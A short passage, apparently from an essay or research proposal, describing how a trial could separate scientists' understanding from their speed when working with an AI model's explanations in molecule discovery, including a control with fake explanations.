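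The trial should also test understanding separately from speed. At the end, each team would work without the model on a related problem, such as predicting which changes to a new molecule would destroy its effect. Teams that had learned a mechanism should do better than teams that had only followed a ranking. If teams with fake explanations made as many confirmed discoveries as teams with real ones, any advantage over teams given only predictions would have come from having something to discuss, whether or not it was true.
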